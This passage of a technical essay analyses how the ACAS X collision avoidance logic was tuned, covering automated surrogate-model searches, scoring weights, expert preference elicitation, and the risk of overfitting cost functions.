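The 6% figure also understates the change for pilots. If it refers to the number of strengthenings, as the other figures refer to numbers of alerts, then ACAS X issued slightly more strengthenings in half as many alerts or fewer, so a pilot who received an alert was more than twice as likely to hear it strengthened.

How much the rise matters depends on the kind of strengthening. A change from "level off" to "climb" is the intended trade, since it gives pilots the instruction that TCAS II might have given at the start. A change from a climb at 1,500 ft/min to one at 2,500 ft/min is more urgent and means that an already disruptive advisory was not enough, which looks more like a defect caused by alerting too late. Holland and colleagues publish only the total for all strengthenings, not a count of each kind.

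The near absence of weakenings could mean that ACAS X ordered climbs only where the full climb was necessary. It could also mean that the new cost, if it applies to later advisories, discouraged weakening a climb just as it discouraged ordering one. When an aircraft is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min, leveling off changes its vertical rate by 1,500 ft/min, while continuing to climb doesn't change it. Some pilots may therefore have kept climbing until "clear of conflict" when TCAS II would have told them to level off. Comparing how far aircraft strayed from their planned altitudes under the two systems would settle this, but Holland and colleagues do not report that comparison.

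The team's simulated pilots also responded on time. A pilot who is slow to obey the first, mild advisory leaves less room for the stronger one that follows. As of 2013, the team had not yet tested the tuned logic with more varied pilot responses.

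## Parallel runway approaches: tuning by automated search

After six runs of the tuning campaign, ACAS X still alerted more often than TCAS II on approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft intentionally fly side by side. In a 2013 MIT thesis, Smith used an automated search to find separate settings for these approaches. As part of ACAS Xo, the settings would apply only to the aircraft on the neighboring approach, while ACAS Xa handled all other traffic.

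Parallel approaches let an airport land more aircraft, and the runways can be as little as 700 ft apart. From October 2010 to March 2011, these approaches accounted for 13% of the advisories recorded in busy US airspace. The share was 54% in Denver, 56% in Atlanta and 93% in San Francisco.

Two aircraft flying side by side barely close on each other. For such slow encounters, TCAS II has a second rule, based on fixed distances instead of the time to closest approach. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives the limits for an advisory between 5,000 and 10,000 ft as 3,341 ft horizontally and 600 ft vertically. Two aircraft correctly lined up with runways 3,000 ft apart are therefore inside the limits whenever their altitudes are similar. The horizontal limit shrinks to 2,126 ft and then 1,215 ft at lower altitudes, so the problem is worse at airports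 on high ground, such as Denver.

Normal maneuvers cause more false alarms. A faster aircraft may overtake the one beside it, or weave slightly while settling onto the radio beam that leads to its runway. An aircraft turning onto its approach may briefly point at the one beside it. A real blunder, in which an aircraft strays toward the other runway, can begin the same way.

### Five settings out of 46

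Smith counted 46 design parameters in ACAS X and picked eight that seemed relevant to parallel approaches. A screening study then measured how strongly each one affected the simulated results. Five had a clear effect on the risk ratio or the alert rate.

| Setting | Change tested | Mean effect on risk ratio | Mean effect on alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert cost | Lowered, between 0.015 and 0.003 | −0.064 | +0.305 |
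| Terminal cycles | Raised, between 0 and 5 | −0.068 | +0.437 |
| Horizontal size of the conflict zone | Raised, between 300 and 1,000 ft | −0.036 | +0.204 |
| Vertical size of the conflict zone | Raised, between 0 and 500 ft | −0.024 | +0.567 |
| Slow-closure range | Raised, between 1,500 and 3,000 ft | +0.037 | +0.074 |

Of these parameters, only the alert cost is itself a cost. The conflict zone is the region around the other aircraft in which the optimizer applies the cost of an NMAC. Its size can differ from the official 500 ft by 100 ft, and a larger zone makes the logic keep aircraft further apart. Terminal cycles are the extra seconds at the end of the modeled encounter. The slow-closure range is the distance at which the logic starts to use vertical as well as horizontal information to estimate the time until a conflict.

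The effect of a setting also varied a lot with the values of the others. For the alert cost, the standard deviation of the effect on the risk ratio was 0.056, almost as large as the effect itself. Adjusting the five settings one at a time could therefore easily miss a good combination.

### Scoring the finished logic

To compare combinations automatically, Smith needed a single number for the performance of each finished logic:

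$$\text{score} = 0.95 \times \text{risk ratio} + 0.05 \times \text{nuisance alert rate}$$

A lower score is better. The nuisance alert rate is the share of encounters that produce an alert, counting only encounters in which no NMAC occurs with or without the system.

This outer objective is separate from the cost function inside ACAS X. For each combination of settings, dynamic programming minimizes the inner cost function and produces a table. A simulation then tests the table on 100,000 encounters, and the outer objective scores the results. The search changes the inner settings to lower that score.

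The inner function penalizes every alert, while the outer objective counts only unnecessary ones. The outer objective also leaves out strengthenings and reversals, and it gives a mild preventive advisory the same weight as an order to climb.

Smith built each of the 100,000 encounters by pairing two tracks from about 140,000 recorded tracks of aircraft landing in poor visibility and moving them onto runways 3,000 ft apart. Smith favored tracks with large deviations by a factor of up to 1,000 and added three kinds of blunder, such as lining up with the wrong runway, each at a rate of one per hundred approaches. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in an NMAC, a far higher rate than in real approaches.

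Under these weights, one NMAC counts as much as roughly 1,300 nuisance alerts. Each additional NMAC adds 0.95/1,429, or 0.00066, to the score, and each additional nuisance alert adds 0.05/98,571, or about 0.0000005.

That rate holds only for this set of encounters, so the weights of 95% and 5% don't measure how much safety matters in general. If one in 100,000 encounters would have ended in an NMAC, then under the same weights one NMAC would count as much as 1.9 million nuisance alerts.

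### Choosing what to simulate next

Testing every combination of ten values for each of four settings and four values for the fifth would take 40,000 rounds of simulation, each with 100,000 encounters. Smith tested 120 combinations. The first 40 came from a Latin hypercube, a sampling plan that spreads points evenly across the ranges of all the settings. A surrogate model then guided the choice of the other 80.

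A surrogate model is a cheap statistical approximation of an expensive test. Smith's was a Kriging model, a type first developed in mining to predict the mineral content of ground between drill holes. It assumes that similar settings give similar scores. The assumed correlation between the scores of two combinations $x$ and $x'$ is:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{5} \theta_j \, |x_j - x'_j|^{p_j}\right)$$

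Here $x_j$ is the value of setting $j$. A large $\theta_j$ means that the score changes quickly as that setting changes, and $p_j$ controls how smooth the change is. The computer fits both to the scores already measured. For any untested combination, the model gives a predicted score $\hat{y}$ and a standard error $\hat{s}$, which is larger for combinations far from those tested.

Simulating only the combination with the best predicted score could trap the search near an early success, while simulating only the most uncertain one would waste effort on poor regions. Smith chose the combination with the highest expected improvement, which takes both into account:

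$$E[I] = (y_{\min} - \hat{y})\,\Phi(z) + \hat{s}\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\min} - \hat{y}}{\hat{s}}$$

Here, $y_{\min}$ is the best score so far, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. In an example with invented numbers, the best score so far is 0.0080.

| | Predicted score | Standard error | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination A | 0.0079 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
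| Combination B | 0.0090 | 0.0020 | 0.00040 |

A will probably beat the best result so far, but only slightly. The search simulates B instead because B could be much better, even though it will probably fall short. The search then adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats the calculation. Developers later also used surrogate models on ACAS Xa.

### The winning settings

The best score came from the 103rd combination. Its risk ratio was 0.0014 and its nuisance alert rate was 12.9%:

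$$0.95 \times 0.0014 + 0.05 \times 0.129 = 0.00133 + 0.00645 \approx 0.0078$$

Nuisance alerts have a weight of only 5% but make up 83% of this score, because almost no NMACs remained. TCAS II scores 0.0226 on the same scale.

| On the encounters used for tuning | ACAS Xo | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs remaining, out of 1,429 | 2 | 7 |
| Risk ratio | 0.0014 | 0.0049 |
| Nuisance alert rate | 12.9% | 35.8% |
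| Encounters with a strengthening | 596 | 1,562 |
| Encounters with a reversal | 236 | 2,283 |

The difference of five NMACs is weak evidence about safety, but the reductions in alerts and reversals are too large to be due to chance. Reversals fell by 90% although the outer objective did not count them. The inner cost function still penalized them, and with fewer alerts there was less advice to reverse.

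The 68th combination had very different settings but did equally well to four decimal places. Smith does not list the ACAS Xa settings of the time, but gives the percentage by which each one changed. The values in the last column of the next table are inferred from those percentages, so they are approximate.

| Setting | Winner | 68th combination | ACAS Xa (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert cost | 0.0038 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
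| Terminal cycles | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Horizontal size of the conflict zone | 278 ft | 324 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Vertical size of the conflict zone | 90 ft | 5 ft | 100 ft |
| Slow-closure range | 2,000 ft | 1,926 ft | 3,000 ft |
| Risk ratio | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | Not given |
| Nuisance alert rate | 12.9% | 13.0% | Not given |

If the inferred values are right, ACAS Xa applied the NMAC cost whenever aircraft were within about 1,000 ft horizontally, twice the official distance. Its costs then cannot be read directly as penalties for the NMACs that analysts counted. A lower alert cost and a larger conflict zone both produce more alerts, so either value is hard to interpret without the other.

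Alert costs of 0.0038 and 0.0050 worked equally well once the other settings had changed to suit them, so the tie between the two combinations also shows that the search did not find a single correct alert cost. Neither value matches the outer objective, which counts one NMAC as equal to 1,300 alerts. With an alert cost of 0.0038, one NMAC equals about 260 alerts if its own cost is 1, or about 170 if it is 0.65, as in the 2013 cost list described earlier.

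The search had reached this score by its 28th chosen combination, and the remaining 52 improved it by less than 0.0001. Smith doubts that engineers could have found such a good balance by hand, because they could probably guess the direction of each change but not its size. That is plausible, but the thesis doesn't compare the result with a hand-tuned version or with a search that picked 120 combinations at random.

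### Restoring one setting at a time

To find out which changes mattered, Smith restored each setting in turn to its ACAS Xa value and kept the other four as tuned.

| Setting restored | NMACs remaining | Nuisance alert rate | Encounters with a strengthening | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12.9% | 596 | 236 |
| Alert cost | 2 | 20.5% | 279 | 296 |
| Terminal cycles | 10 | 10.7% | 171 | 161 |
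| Horizontal size of the conflict zone | 0 | 51.6% | 196 | 797 |
| Vertical size of the conflict zone | 2 | 24.1% | 524 | 487 |
| Slow-closure range | 0 | 70.9% | 6,665 | 844 |

Raising the alert cost removed far fewer nuisance alerts than shrinking the horizontal zone or shortening the slow-closure range. This makes sense for aircraft that are supposed to be close together, because sensor errors can easily make a normal approach look dangerous. The simulated sensors had a typical bearing error of 10°, which at 3,000 ft shifts the other aircraft's apparent position by about 500 ft, a large error for a conflict zone of 1,000 ft.

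The slow-closure range probably had such a large effect because its old value, about 3,000 ft, was the distance between the runways. Two aircraft flying correctly side by side would have been right at the threshold. (Smith writes that the lower value activates the slow-closure calculation earlier. If the calculation starts when the distance falls below the threshold, a lower value activates it later, which fits the drop in alerts better.)

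The number of terminal cycles was the only setting the search moved toward more alerting. With only three cycles, advisories stopped too early in these slow encounters, and ten NMACs remained instead of two.

The table also shows that the last two NMACs were avoidable. Both disappeared when either the old horizontal zone or the old slow-closure range was restored, but avoiding them meant nuisance alerts in more than half of the harmless encounters. Smith discounts these two NMACs because the aircraft converged very slowly near the ground, where the system may not issue advisories, and argues that an alert higher up would have been undesirable.

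### When the conflict zone shrinks to zero

The search could set the vertical size of the conflict zone anywhere from 0 to 100 ft. It tried 0 ft seven times, and each time the logic failed badly, leaving between 29% and 54% of the 1,429 NMACs (roughly 420 to 770). Two of the three combinations listed at 1 ft failed in the same way. No combination that the search tried at 2 ft or more had a risk ratio above 0.015.

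Above this cliff, the vertical size hardly mattered. Four combinations that differed almost only in vertical size (28, 39, 66 and 91 ft) each left one NMAC and had a nuisance alert rate of 21.4%.

Smith does not discuss the jump, but the grid of the cost table is a likely cause. The table stores costs only at certain altitudes, and a 2013 version had 31 of them across a range of 8,000 ft. Any zone that contains the grid point at zero, but not the next one, should produce the same table. If the zone shrinks until it excludes the point at zero too, the cost of an NMAC disappears. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a logic without that cost should never alert, and these versions still alerted in 6% to 11% of the harmless encounters.

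The same mechanism might explain why restoring the vertical size from 90 ft to about 100 ft nearly doubled the nuisance alert rate, if the grid has a point at exactly 100 ft. Some combinations listed at 100 ft show no such rise, but their values may have been slightly below 100 ft before rounding.

A Kriging model fits a cliff poorly because it predicts similar scores for neighboring settings. Good results at 4 or 5 ft made zero look promising, so the search kept returning to it. Nine of its 80 simulations fell on the wrong side of the cliff. The 68th combination scored as well as the winner, but its vertical size of 5 ft put it only a few feet from the edge.

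The failures were visible only because Smith kept the official definition of an NMAC for scoring while the search adjusted the zone that the optimizer tried to avoid. If the score had also used the adjustable zone, shrinking that zone would have meant that fewer encounters counted as near collisions. A zone of zero height would have looked almost perfectly safe, with few nuisance alerts, while hundreds of aircraft still passed within 100 ft of each other.

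### How the weights were picked

The search found good settings for a given objective, but someone still had to choose that objective. Smith repeated the search with six pairs of weights and compared the best settings from each.

| Weight on risk ratio / nuisance alerts | NMACs remaining | Risk ratio | Nuisance alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% / 2.5% | 1 | 0.0007 | 17.0% |
| 95% / 5% | 2 | 0.0014 | 12.9% |
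| 92.5% / 7.5% | 3 | 0.0021 | 13.1% |
| 90% / 10% | 3 | 0.0021 | 12.8% |
| 85% / 15% | 4 | 0.0028 | 11.6% |
| 80% / 20% | 8 | 0.0056 | 10.3% |

Smith rejected the first pair because avoiding one more NMAC did not justify so many extra nuisance alerts, and the last four because they resulted in more NMACs while only slightly reducing alerts. As a check, Smith ranked combinations by hand according to overall performance, and the ranking agreed with the 95% and 5% weights.

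Smith therefore chose the weights by judging results. Results are easier to judge than the inner costs, because an engineer can look at two NMACs and a 12.9% alert rate and decide whether they are acceptable. But the winning logic's good score is not separate evidence that the weights were right, since Smith chose them partly because they led to that logic. The thesis suggests learning the weights from experts' preferences in future work.

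The differences between the winners were also small compared with the noise in the simulations. One combination came up in two of the searches with the same listed settings, but it left one NMAC in the first and three in the second. A gap of one or two NMACs is therefore weak evidence for preferring one pair of weights to another.

Not every search found the best logic for its weights. The winner for 92.5% and 7.5% was worse on both measures than the winner for 95% and 5%. With the 92.5% and 7.5% weights, it scored 0.0117, while the other logic would have scored a better 0.0110. Eighty simulations were enough to find a good region but not the best combination in it.

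### Encounters outside the tuning set

A logic tuned on one set of encounters may overfit to that set, so Smith tested the winning logic on two more. Both came from a statistical model of landing aircraft, again with runways 3,000 ft apart. One set contained frequent blunders, and the other contained only sideways deviations from the approach path.

| | With blunders: ACAS Xo | With blunders: TCAS II | Deviations only: ACAS Xo | Deviations only: TCAS II |
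|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs without a system | 877 | 877 | 156 | 156 |
| NMACs remaining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Nuisance alert rate | 2.2% | 13.3% | 4.2% | 18.1% |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 158 | 111 | 107 | 376 |
| Encounters with a reversal | 27 | 224 | 38 | 925 |

ACAS Xo kept its advantage in nuisance alerts in both sets. In the set with blunders, however, it strengthened its advice more often than TCAS II. Smith considers this unimportant next to the drop in alerts, but ACAS Xo would have failed the equal-or-better rule if the rule were read strictly.

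Another test, with normal approaches and no NMACs, better shows the nuisance to pilots. Smith varied how far one aircraft was behind the other and how fast it was catching up, and ran 10,000 encounters for each combination. With realistic navigation errors, TCAS II alerted in 30% or more of encounters in the worst combinations. ACAS Xo alerted in at most about 6% with one type of navigation and about 3% with the others.

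Average results can hide blunders that the system handles badly. For runways 3,000 ft apart, Smith calculated the latest moment an alert could still prevent an NMAC under the worst combination of speeds and positions. Smith assumed the pilot responds after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 2,500 ft/min.

| Blunder | Latest useful alert | ACAS Xo's alert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden 30° change of course | 9 s | 3 s | NMAC avoided |
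| Sudden 45° change of course | 4 s | 3 s | NMAC avoided |
| Steady turn of 1° per second | 22 s | 20 s | NMAC avoided |
| Steady turn of 3° per second | 9 s | 10 s | NMAC, with 63 ft of vertical separation |

A steady turn is harder to detect because the aircraft converge slowly at first. Smith considers a turn of 3° per second a reasonable blunder to plan for, and recommends paying more attention to turns in future work. Removing the pilot's delay would help more than a faster climb. Each 2.5 seconds of delay removed gives the system another 2 to 3 seconds to decide, while climbing at 2,500 ft/min instead of 1,500 ft/min adds at most about one second.

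The tuned logic is also specific to the runway spacing. When two aircraft were at the same altitude, ACAS Xo alerted within 2,125 ft and TCAS II within 1,375 ft. On runways 1,500 or 2,000 ft apart, ACAS Xo could therefore alert when TCAS II would not. However, ACAS Xo alerted over a much narrower range of altitudes. With the aircraft 1,000 ft apart laterally, it alerted only if the other aircraft was between 200 ft below and 300 ft above, while TCAS II alerted up to 600 ft away vertically. ACAS Xo usually began with an advisory to climb or descend, whereas TCAS II began with a preventive advisory. The outer objective counted either as one alert, so the milder preventive advisory scored no better.

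ACAS Xo now has two modes for parallel approaches, described in the FAA's 2024 guidance. CSPO-3000 adjusts the alerting thresholds for approaches in poor visibility to runways at least 3,000 ft apart, and still warns the crew if the neighboring aircraft blunders. For visual approaches to closer runways, the crew can designate one aircraft they have in sight, and the system suppresses all alerts about it while still protecting against the rest. As of September 2023, nobody had applied for certification under the FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa and Xo, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), so neither mode had a service record.

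## Supervised search and expert preferences after the flight test

During the tuning campaign, engineers themselves mostly worked out which costs to change. By June 2014, an automated search was doing much of that work. In an overview of the program, Castle describes "supervised optimization", in which a computer generates and tests settings while analysts indicate which results they prefer.

### A fast loop and a weekly loop

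The fast loop has three steps. A surrogate model like Smith's takes about five seconds to choose the next settings to try. The settings include the costs of a reversal, a strengthening and a change in vertical rate, as well as the random acceleration assumed in the motion model. Dynamic programming then computes a table in about 5 minutes, and a simulation tests it in about 20 minutes. The result goes back into the surrogate model.

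Each cycle took 20 to 25 minutes, so a search running continuously could test 400 to 500 candidates a week. Lepird (2015) reports in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, an MIT thesis written with Lincoln Laboratory, that the simulation took 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes. A standard genetic algorithm, which improves a population of designs over many generations, would have needed nearly three months for 50 generations of 100 designs.

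In the slow loop, which ran weekly, analysts compared the best candidates in an interactive viewer, along with results from flight tests and operational suitability studies. They then revised the objective that the search used to score candidates, and the search continued.

Analysts still had to choose the weights in the score, but the search could now find the costs. To reduce reversals, they could give reversals more weight instead of guessing which cost to change.

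### Alert counts from run 9 to run 12

Castle compares three runs with TCAS II on the same set of encounters.

| Logic | Encounters with an alert | Relative to TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| Run 9, used in the 2013 flight test | 98,546 | 70% |
| Run 11 | 118,576 | 85% |
| Run 12, active surveillance | 94,035 | 67% |
| Run 12, ADS-B | 86,115 | 61% |
| TCAS II | 140,265 | 100% |

Active surveillance means interrogating the intruder's transponder, as TCAS II does. With ADS-B, the intruder broadcasts its own position, usually from satellite navigation.

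Run 9's reduction is smaller here than in the 2013 paper because Castle's set includes parallel approaches and all military and formation flights. Parallel approaches alone probably don't explain the gap. Suppose they produced 13% of TCAS II's alerts, as in the 2010 and 2011 monitoring data, and ACAS X alerted 38% more often there, as it did after six runs. If the 59% reduction that Holland and colleagues reported held in all other traffic, the overall reduction would be 46%. Military and formation flights, or some other difference between the sets, must account for the rest.

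Run 11 alerted 20% more often than run 9. It was almost certainly the run labeled in Castle's chart as the first tuned for altimetry bias, because the chart's other two labels are for run 9 (the flight test) and run 12 (the first tuned for ADS-B).

Altimetry bias is a lasting error in an aircraft's measured altitude. Random errors partly cancel out over several readings, but the error from an altimeter that always reads 60 ft too high does not. Because the readings are consistent, the system can assign a high probability to two aircraft passing safely when they won't.

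Castle does not explain why allowing for this raised the number of alerts, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. The calculation assumes that the combined error of the two altimeters has a standard deviation of 70 ft, which is an invented figure.

| Measured vertical separation | Chance that the true separation is below 100 ft |
|---|---|
| 150 ft | 24% |
| 200 ft | 8% |
| 250 ft | 1.6% |
| 300 ft | 0.2% |

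Without altimeter errors, all four chances would be zero. At the 2011 alert cost of 0.01, an alert is justified only if it reduces the risk by at least one percentage point. If the advisory removes nearly all the risk, allowing for altimeter error justifies alerts up to a measured separation of about 260 ft.

Scoring can have the same effect. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) calculates the risk ratio from the probability of an NMAC in each encounter, given a standard model of altimeter error. Under the invented error above, a pass at 150 ft would count as about a quarter of an NMAC. A search that minimizes this score will favor settings that produce more separation, and these settings often alert more.

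Run 11 therefore probably alerted more often because it covered a real hazard that earlier runs had not. With active surveillance, run 12 alerted in 21% fewer encounters than run 11, and Castle reports that it also had fewer NMACs when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. According to Rosenkrans, Castle put the probability of an NMAC at 40% to 60% of TCAS II's.

ADS-B reduced run 12's alerts by a further 8%, probably because more accurate horizontal positions make it easier to rule out aircraft that will pass safely to one side.

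### Learning weights from comparisons

Smith had only two metrics to balance and could try six pairs of weights. With twelve metrics, trying three values for each weight would require more than 500,000 searches. Lepird's solution was to show experts two finished designs and ask which they preferred, if either. Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer published the method the same year in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*.

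The method assumes that an expert scores each design by a weighted sum of its results. The weights vary slightly from one answer to the next, so the expert can be inconsistent. If $x$ and $y$ are the results of two designs and $\mu$ is the expert's average set of weights, the probability of preferring $x$ is:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu \cdot (x-y)}{\sigma_{x-y}}\right)$$

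Here $\Phi$ is the same function as in Smith's search, and $\sigma_{x-y}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted difference between the designs. (The thesis prints the variance instead, but the derivation gives the standard deviation.) An answer of "no preference" has a similar formula.

The computer infers the weights from the expert's answers. For example, an expert might compare these two designs. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

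| | Safety score | Score for few alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Design B | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The expert chooses B. If the expert's weights averaged 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for alerts, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of this choice would be about 0.1%. With equal weights, it would be about 99%. The choice is therefore strong evidence against the first pair of weights.

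Bayes' rule combines all the answers with a prior, which is a starting belief about the weights. Lepird centered the prior on the weights already in use, so a few answers would adjust those weights without discarding them. Lepird also proved that the resulting distribution has no separate local peaks where a search for the most probable weights could get stuck, if the variation in the weights is fixed and the prior has a suitable shape.

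The method can also choose which two designs to ask experts to compare. For each possible pair, it estimates how uncertain the weights would remain after each answer, then selects the pair expected to leave the least uncertainty.

### Tests with simulated and real experts

Lepird first tested the method on a simulated expert with known weights, using 100 random designs with three metrics each. The error was the angle between the true and estimated weights, averaged over 100 trials. When the expert made no mistakes, the method with chosen questions learned fastest, random questions came second, and an older method based on linear programming came third.

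The differences were larger when the simulated expert made mistakes. The older method did only slightly better than guessing, because contradictory answers kept it from narrowing down the weights. Lepird's method continued to improve. The test was demanding because, with the published settings, the expert would have had no preference in more than four fifths of random pairs. But it assumed that the expert used a weighted sum, which real experts may not do.

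In a small trial on ACAS X, Lepird varied two settings and measured only NMACs and alerts. After 50 simulations, he split the search into two branches of 50 more simulations each. One kept the original weights of 0.99 for NMACs and 0.01 for alerts. The other used weights of 0.508 and 0.492, inferred from an expert's comparisons. The first branch concentrated on safety and neglected alerts, while the second found designs closer to the balance the expert wanted.

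The score first compares each metric with its own target rate, so the weights reflect how important it is to meet each target. The nearly equal weights therefore don't mean that the expert considered an alert as bad as an NMAC, and they can't be compared directly with Smith's 95% and 5% or with the costs inside the table.

### The twelve-metric search

In the full application, the search adjusted the eight most important costs and measured twelve metrics. After several weeks, Lepird's team showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research program SESAR, possible manufacturers and pilot associations. These groups compared the designs and commented on them. They found metrics 1 and 2 better than expected and wanted metrics 3 and 4 improved, even if that made the first two worse. They also wanted metric 12 improved.

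Lepird published the numbers but withheld the names of the metrics to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities "on public trial". The values below are averages over the designs produced before and after the weights changed.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
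| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.037 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.646 | 0.630 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

Metrics 1 and 2 are probably the chances of an NMAC with one and with both aircraft equipped, since their values are similar in size to those in Castle's safety charts. If so, the experts thought ACAS X was safe enough to trade some safety for other improvements. The weight on these two metrics fell from 0.30 to 0.15, but neither metric changed noticeably.

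The new weights matched the experts' comments, which the computer had not used. All three metrics the experts wanted to improve did so, but the changes in the metrics corresponded only loosely to the new weights. The weight on metric 12 more than quadrupled, but the metric improved by only 3%. The weight on metric 6 rose almost sevenfold, but the metric became slightly worse, if lower is better for it too. Metric 11 fell by 90% although its weight was halved, which may be due to a misplaced decimal point.

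Lepird warns that the second stage started from the best results of the first, so some improvement was likely whatever weights were used. A fair test would also have continued the search with the old weights, as in the small trial, but the team lacked the computing time and staff.

Five designs form only ten different pairs, which is too few to determine twelve weights, so the prior must have had a large influence. The model also has a single set of average weights, so it treats a disagreement between pilots and manufacturers as if one expert had been inconsistent.

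### Traffic advisories without weights

Lepird tuned traffic advisories, the earlier warnings that help pilots find an intruder by eye, without using weights. The main aim was to reduce traffic advisories and surprise advisories, which are resolution advisories not preceded by a traffic advisory at least six seconds earlier. A genetic algorithm searched for the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. FAA experts could then choose from these designs.

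The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories, so the aircraft flew the same paths under every rule. Lepird could therefore store the costs from 100,000 encounters and reuse them to test each new rule. Each test took 1.67 seconds on one computer, compared with about three minutes on 64 nodes for a full simulation.

The first front was worse than TCAS II. If ACAS X had issued as many traffic advisories as TCAS II, it would have issued about three times as many surprise advisories. Matching TCAS II's number of surprise advisories would have required twice as many traffic advisories.

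The problem arose because the team had retuned the costs to improve safety at high vertical rates and reduce alerts when aircraft level off. These changes disrupted the rule for issuing traffic advisories, which had worked in earlier tests. ACAS X uses the same cost table for traffic advisories as for resolution advisories. The rule required that staying silent have a high expected cost and that the lowest-cost resolution advisory cost little more than silence.

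Lepird saw from plots of the table that it failed during the short wait before the logic picks a direction for aircraft at nearly the same altitude. Silence has a high cost during this wait, but every advisory has an even higher cost, so the second condition fails. The pilots then heard nothing until the resolution advisory.

Lepird changed the rule to require either condition instead of both, and ran the search again.

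| | TCAS II | ACAS X with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisories | 1,224 | 1,056 |
| Surprise advisories | 13 | 13 |
| Traffic advisories that stopped and restarted | 31 | 11 |
| Average duration | 24.3 s | 22.9 s |

Adjusting the old rule's thresholds could not have achieved this, because the search had already found the best tradeoffs that rule allowed. Optimizing a single weighted score would have made this limit harder to see, because it would have produced one design without showing that every alternative was also poor.

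Mapping a Pareto front becomes impractical with twelve metrics and slow simulations, because the number of designs needed to cover it grows exponentially with the number of metrics. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a person's preferences to guide a search toward the front. It reports better results than competing methods on three artificial and three engineering problems, including one on car side impacts.

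### Can designers overfit a cost function?

All of this tuning adjusts an objective until the results look right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls this practice trial-and-error reward design and treats it as a warning sign. (A reward function is a cost function with the signs reversed.) The paper examines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and reports the practice in all eight driving projects whose researchers described their design process.

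They object on principle to changing the reward function to suit a particular solution, because the function defines the problem. They also object that designers may overfit it to the situations they test, with unknown effects elsewhere.

A reward function can also produce acceptable driving in tests while implying absurd preferences. Knox and colleagues could check nine reward functions, and seven of them gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to leaving the car parked. Even the most cautious of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do.

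In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested directly for overfitting. They used a simple grid game in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one.

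They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward function for the game. Of these, 25 wrote one that was correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote one that was also correct when they were in opposite corners.

The first result applies only partly to ACAS X. Dynamic programming calculates the best action for the model directly, so there is no learning process for the costs to overfit. But the costs depend on the other settings, as Smith's two equally good combinations showed, so a team that changed the grid or the pilot model would probably have to tune the costs again. The second result is more relevant to the main worry about ACAS X, that costs tuned on one set of encounters may fail in others.

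### Fixed measures and separate tests

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. Designers may adjust extra rewards that only help the program find a solution, provided they define the real goal separately. They may also change the goal if the results have changed their understanding of what they want.

The tuning of ACAS X mostly fits these exceptions. The developers use the costs in the table to produce good logic, and they judge that logic by measures the search cannot change. The definition of an NMAC stays the same, and TCAS II provides a benchmark. The International Civil Aviation Organization also limits the risk ratio of systems equivalent to TCAS to 0.18 against an unequipped intruder and 0.04 against an equipped one. Such limits can rule out a design. In their 2022 study for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters and air taxis, Katz and colleagues found that logic that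 only changed the aircraft's speed met neither limit.

The weekly changes to the weights are harder to defend because they alter the score that defines success. Knox and colleagues accept changes like giving metric 12 more weight because pilots and regulators disliked the results, but they would not accept changing a weight only to make a favored design win.

A search can overfit to a particular set of encounters even when the measures are fixed. Suppose 100 candidates are equally safe, and each would leave an average of 20 NMACs in a random sample of encounters. If each candidate is tested on its own sample, the luckiest will leave only about 10. A team that picks that candidate will see about 20 in a new sample. Testing all candidates on the same encounters makes the comparison fairer, but the search can then favor candidates that happen to suit that set.

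Separate test sets can expose this. Smith's tuned logic kept its advantage in nuisance alerts on two sets that the search had not used. The ACAS X team also drew its encounters from several sources. But if analysts revise the objective every week after looking at results from the same test sets, those sets gradually become part of the tuning and stop being independent.

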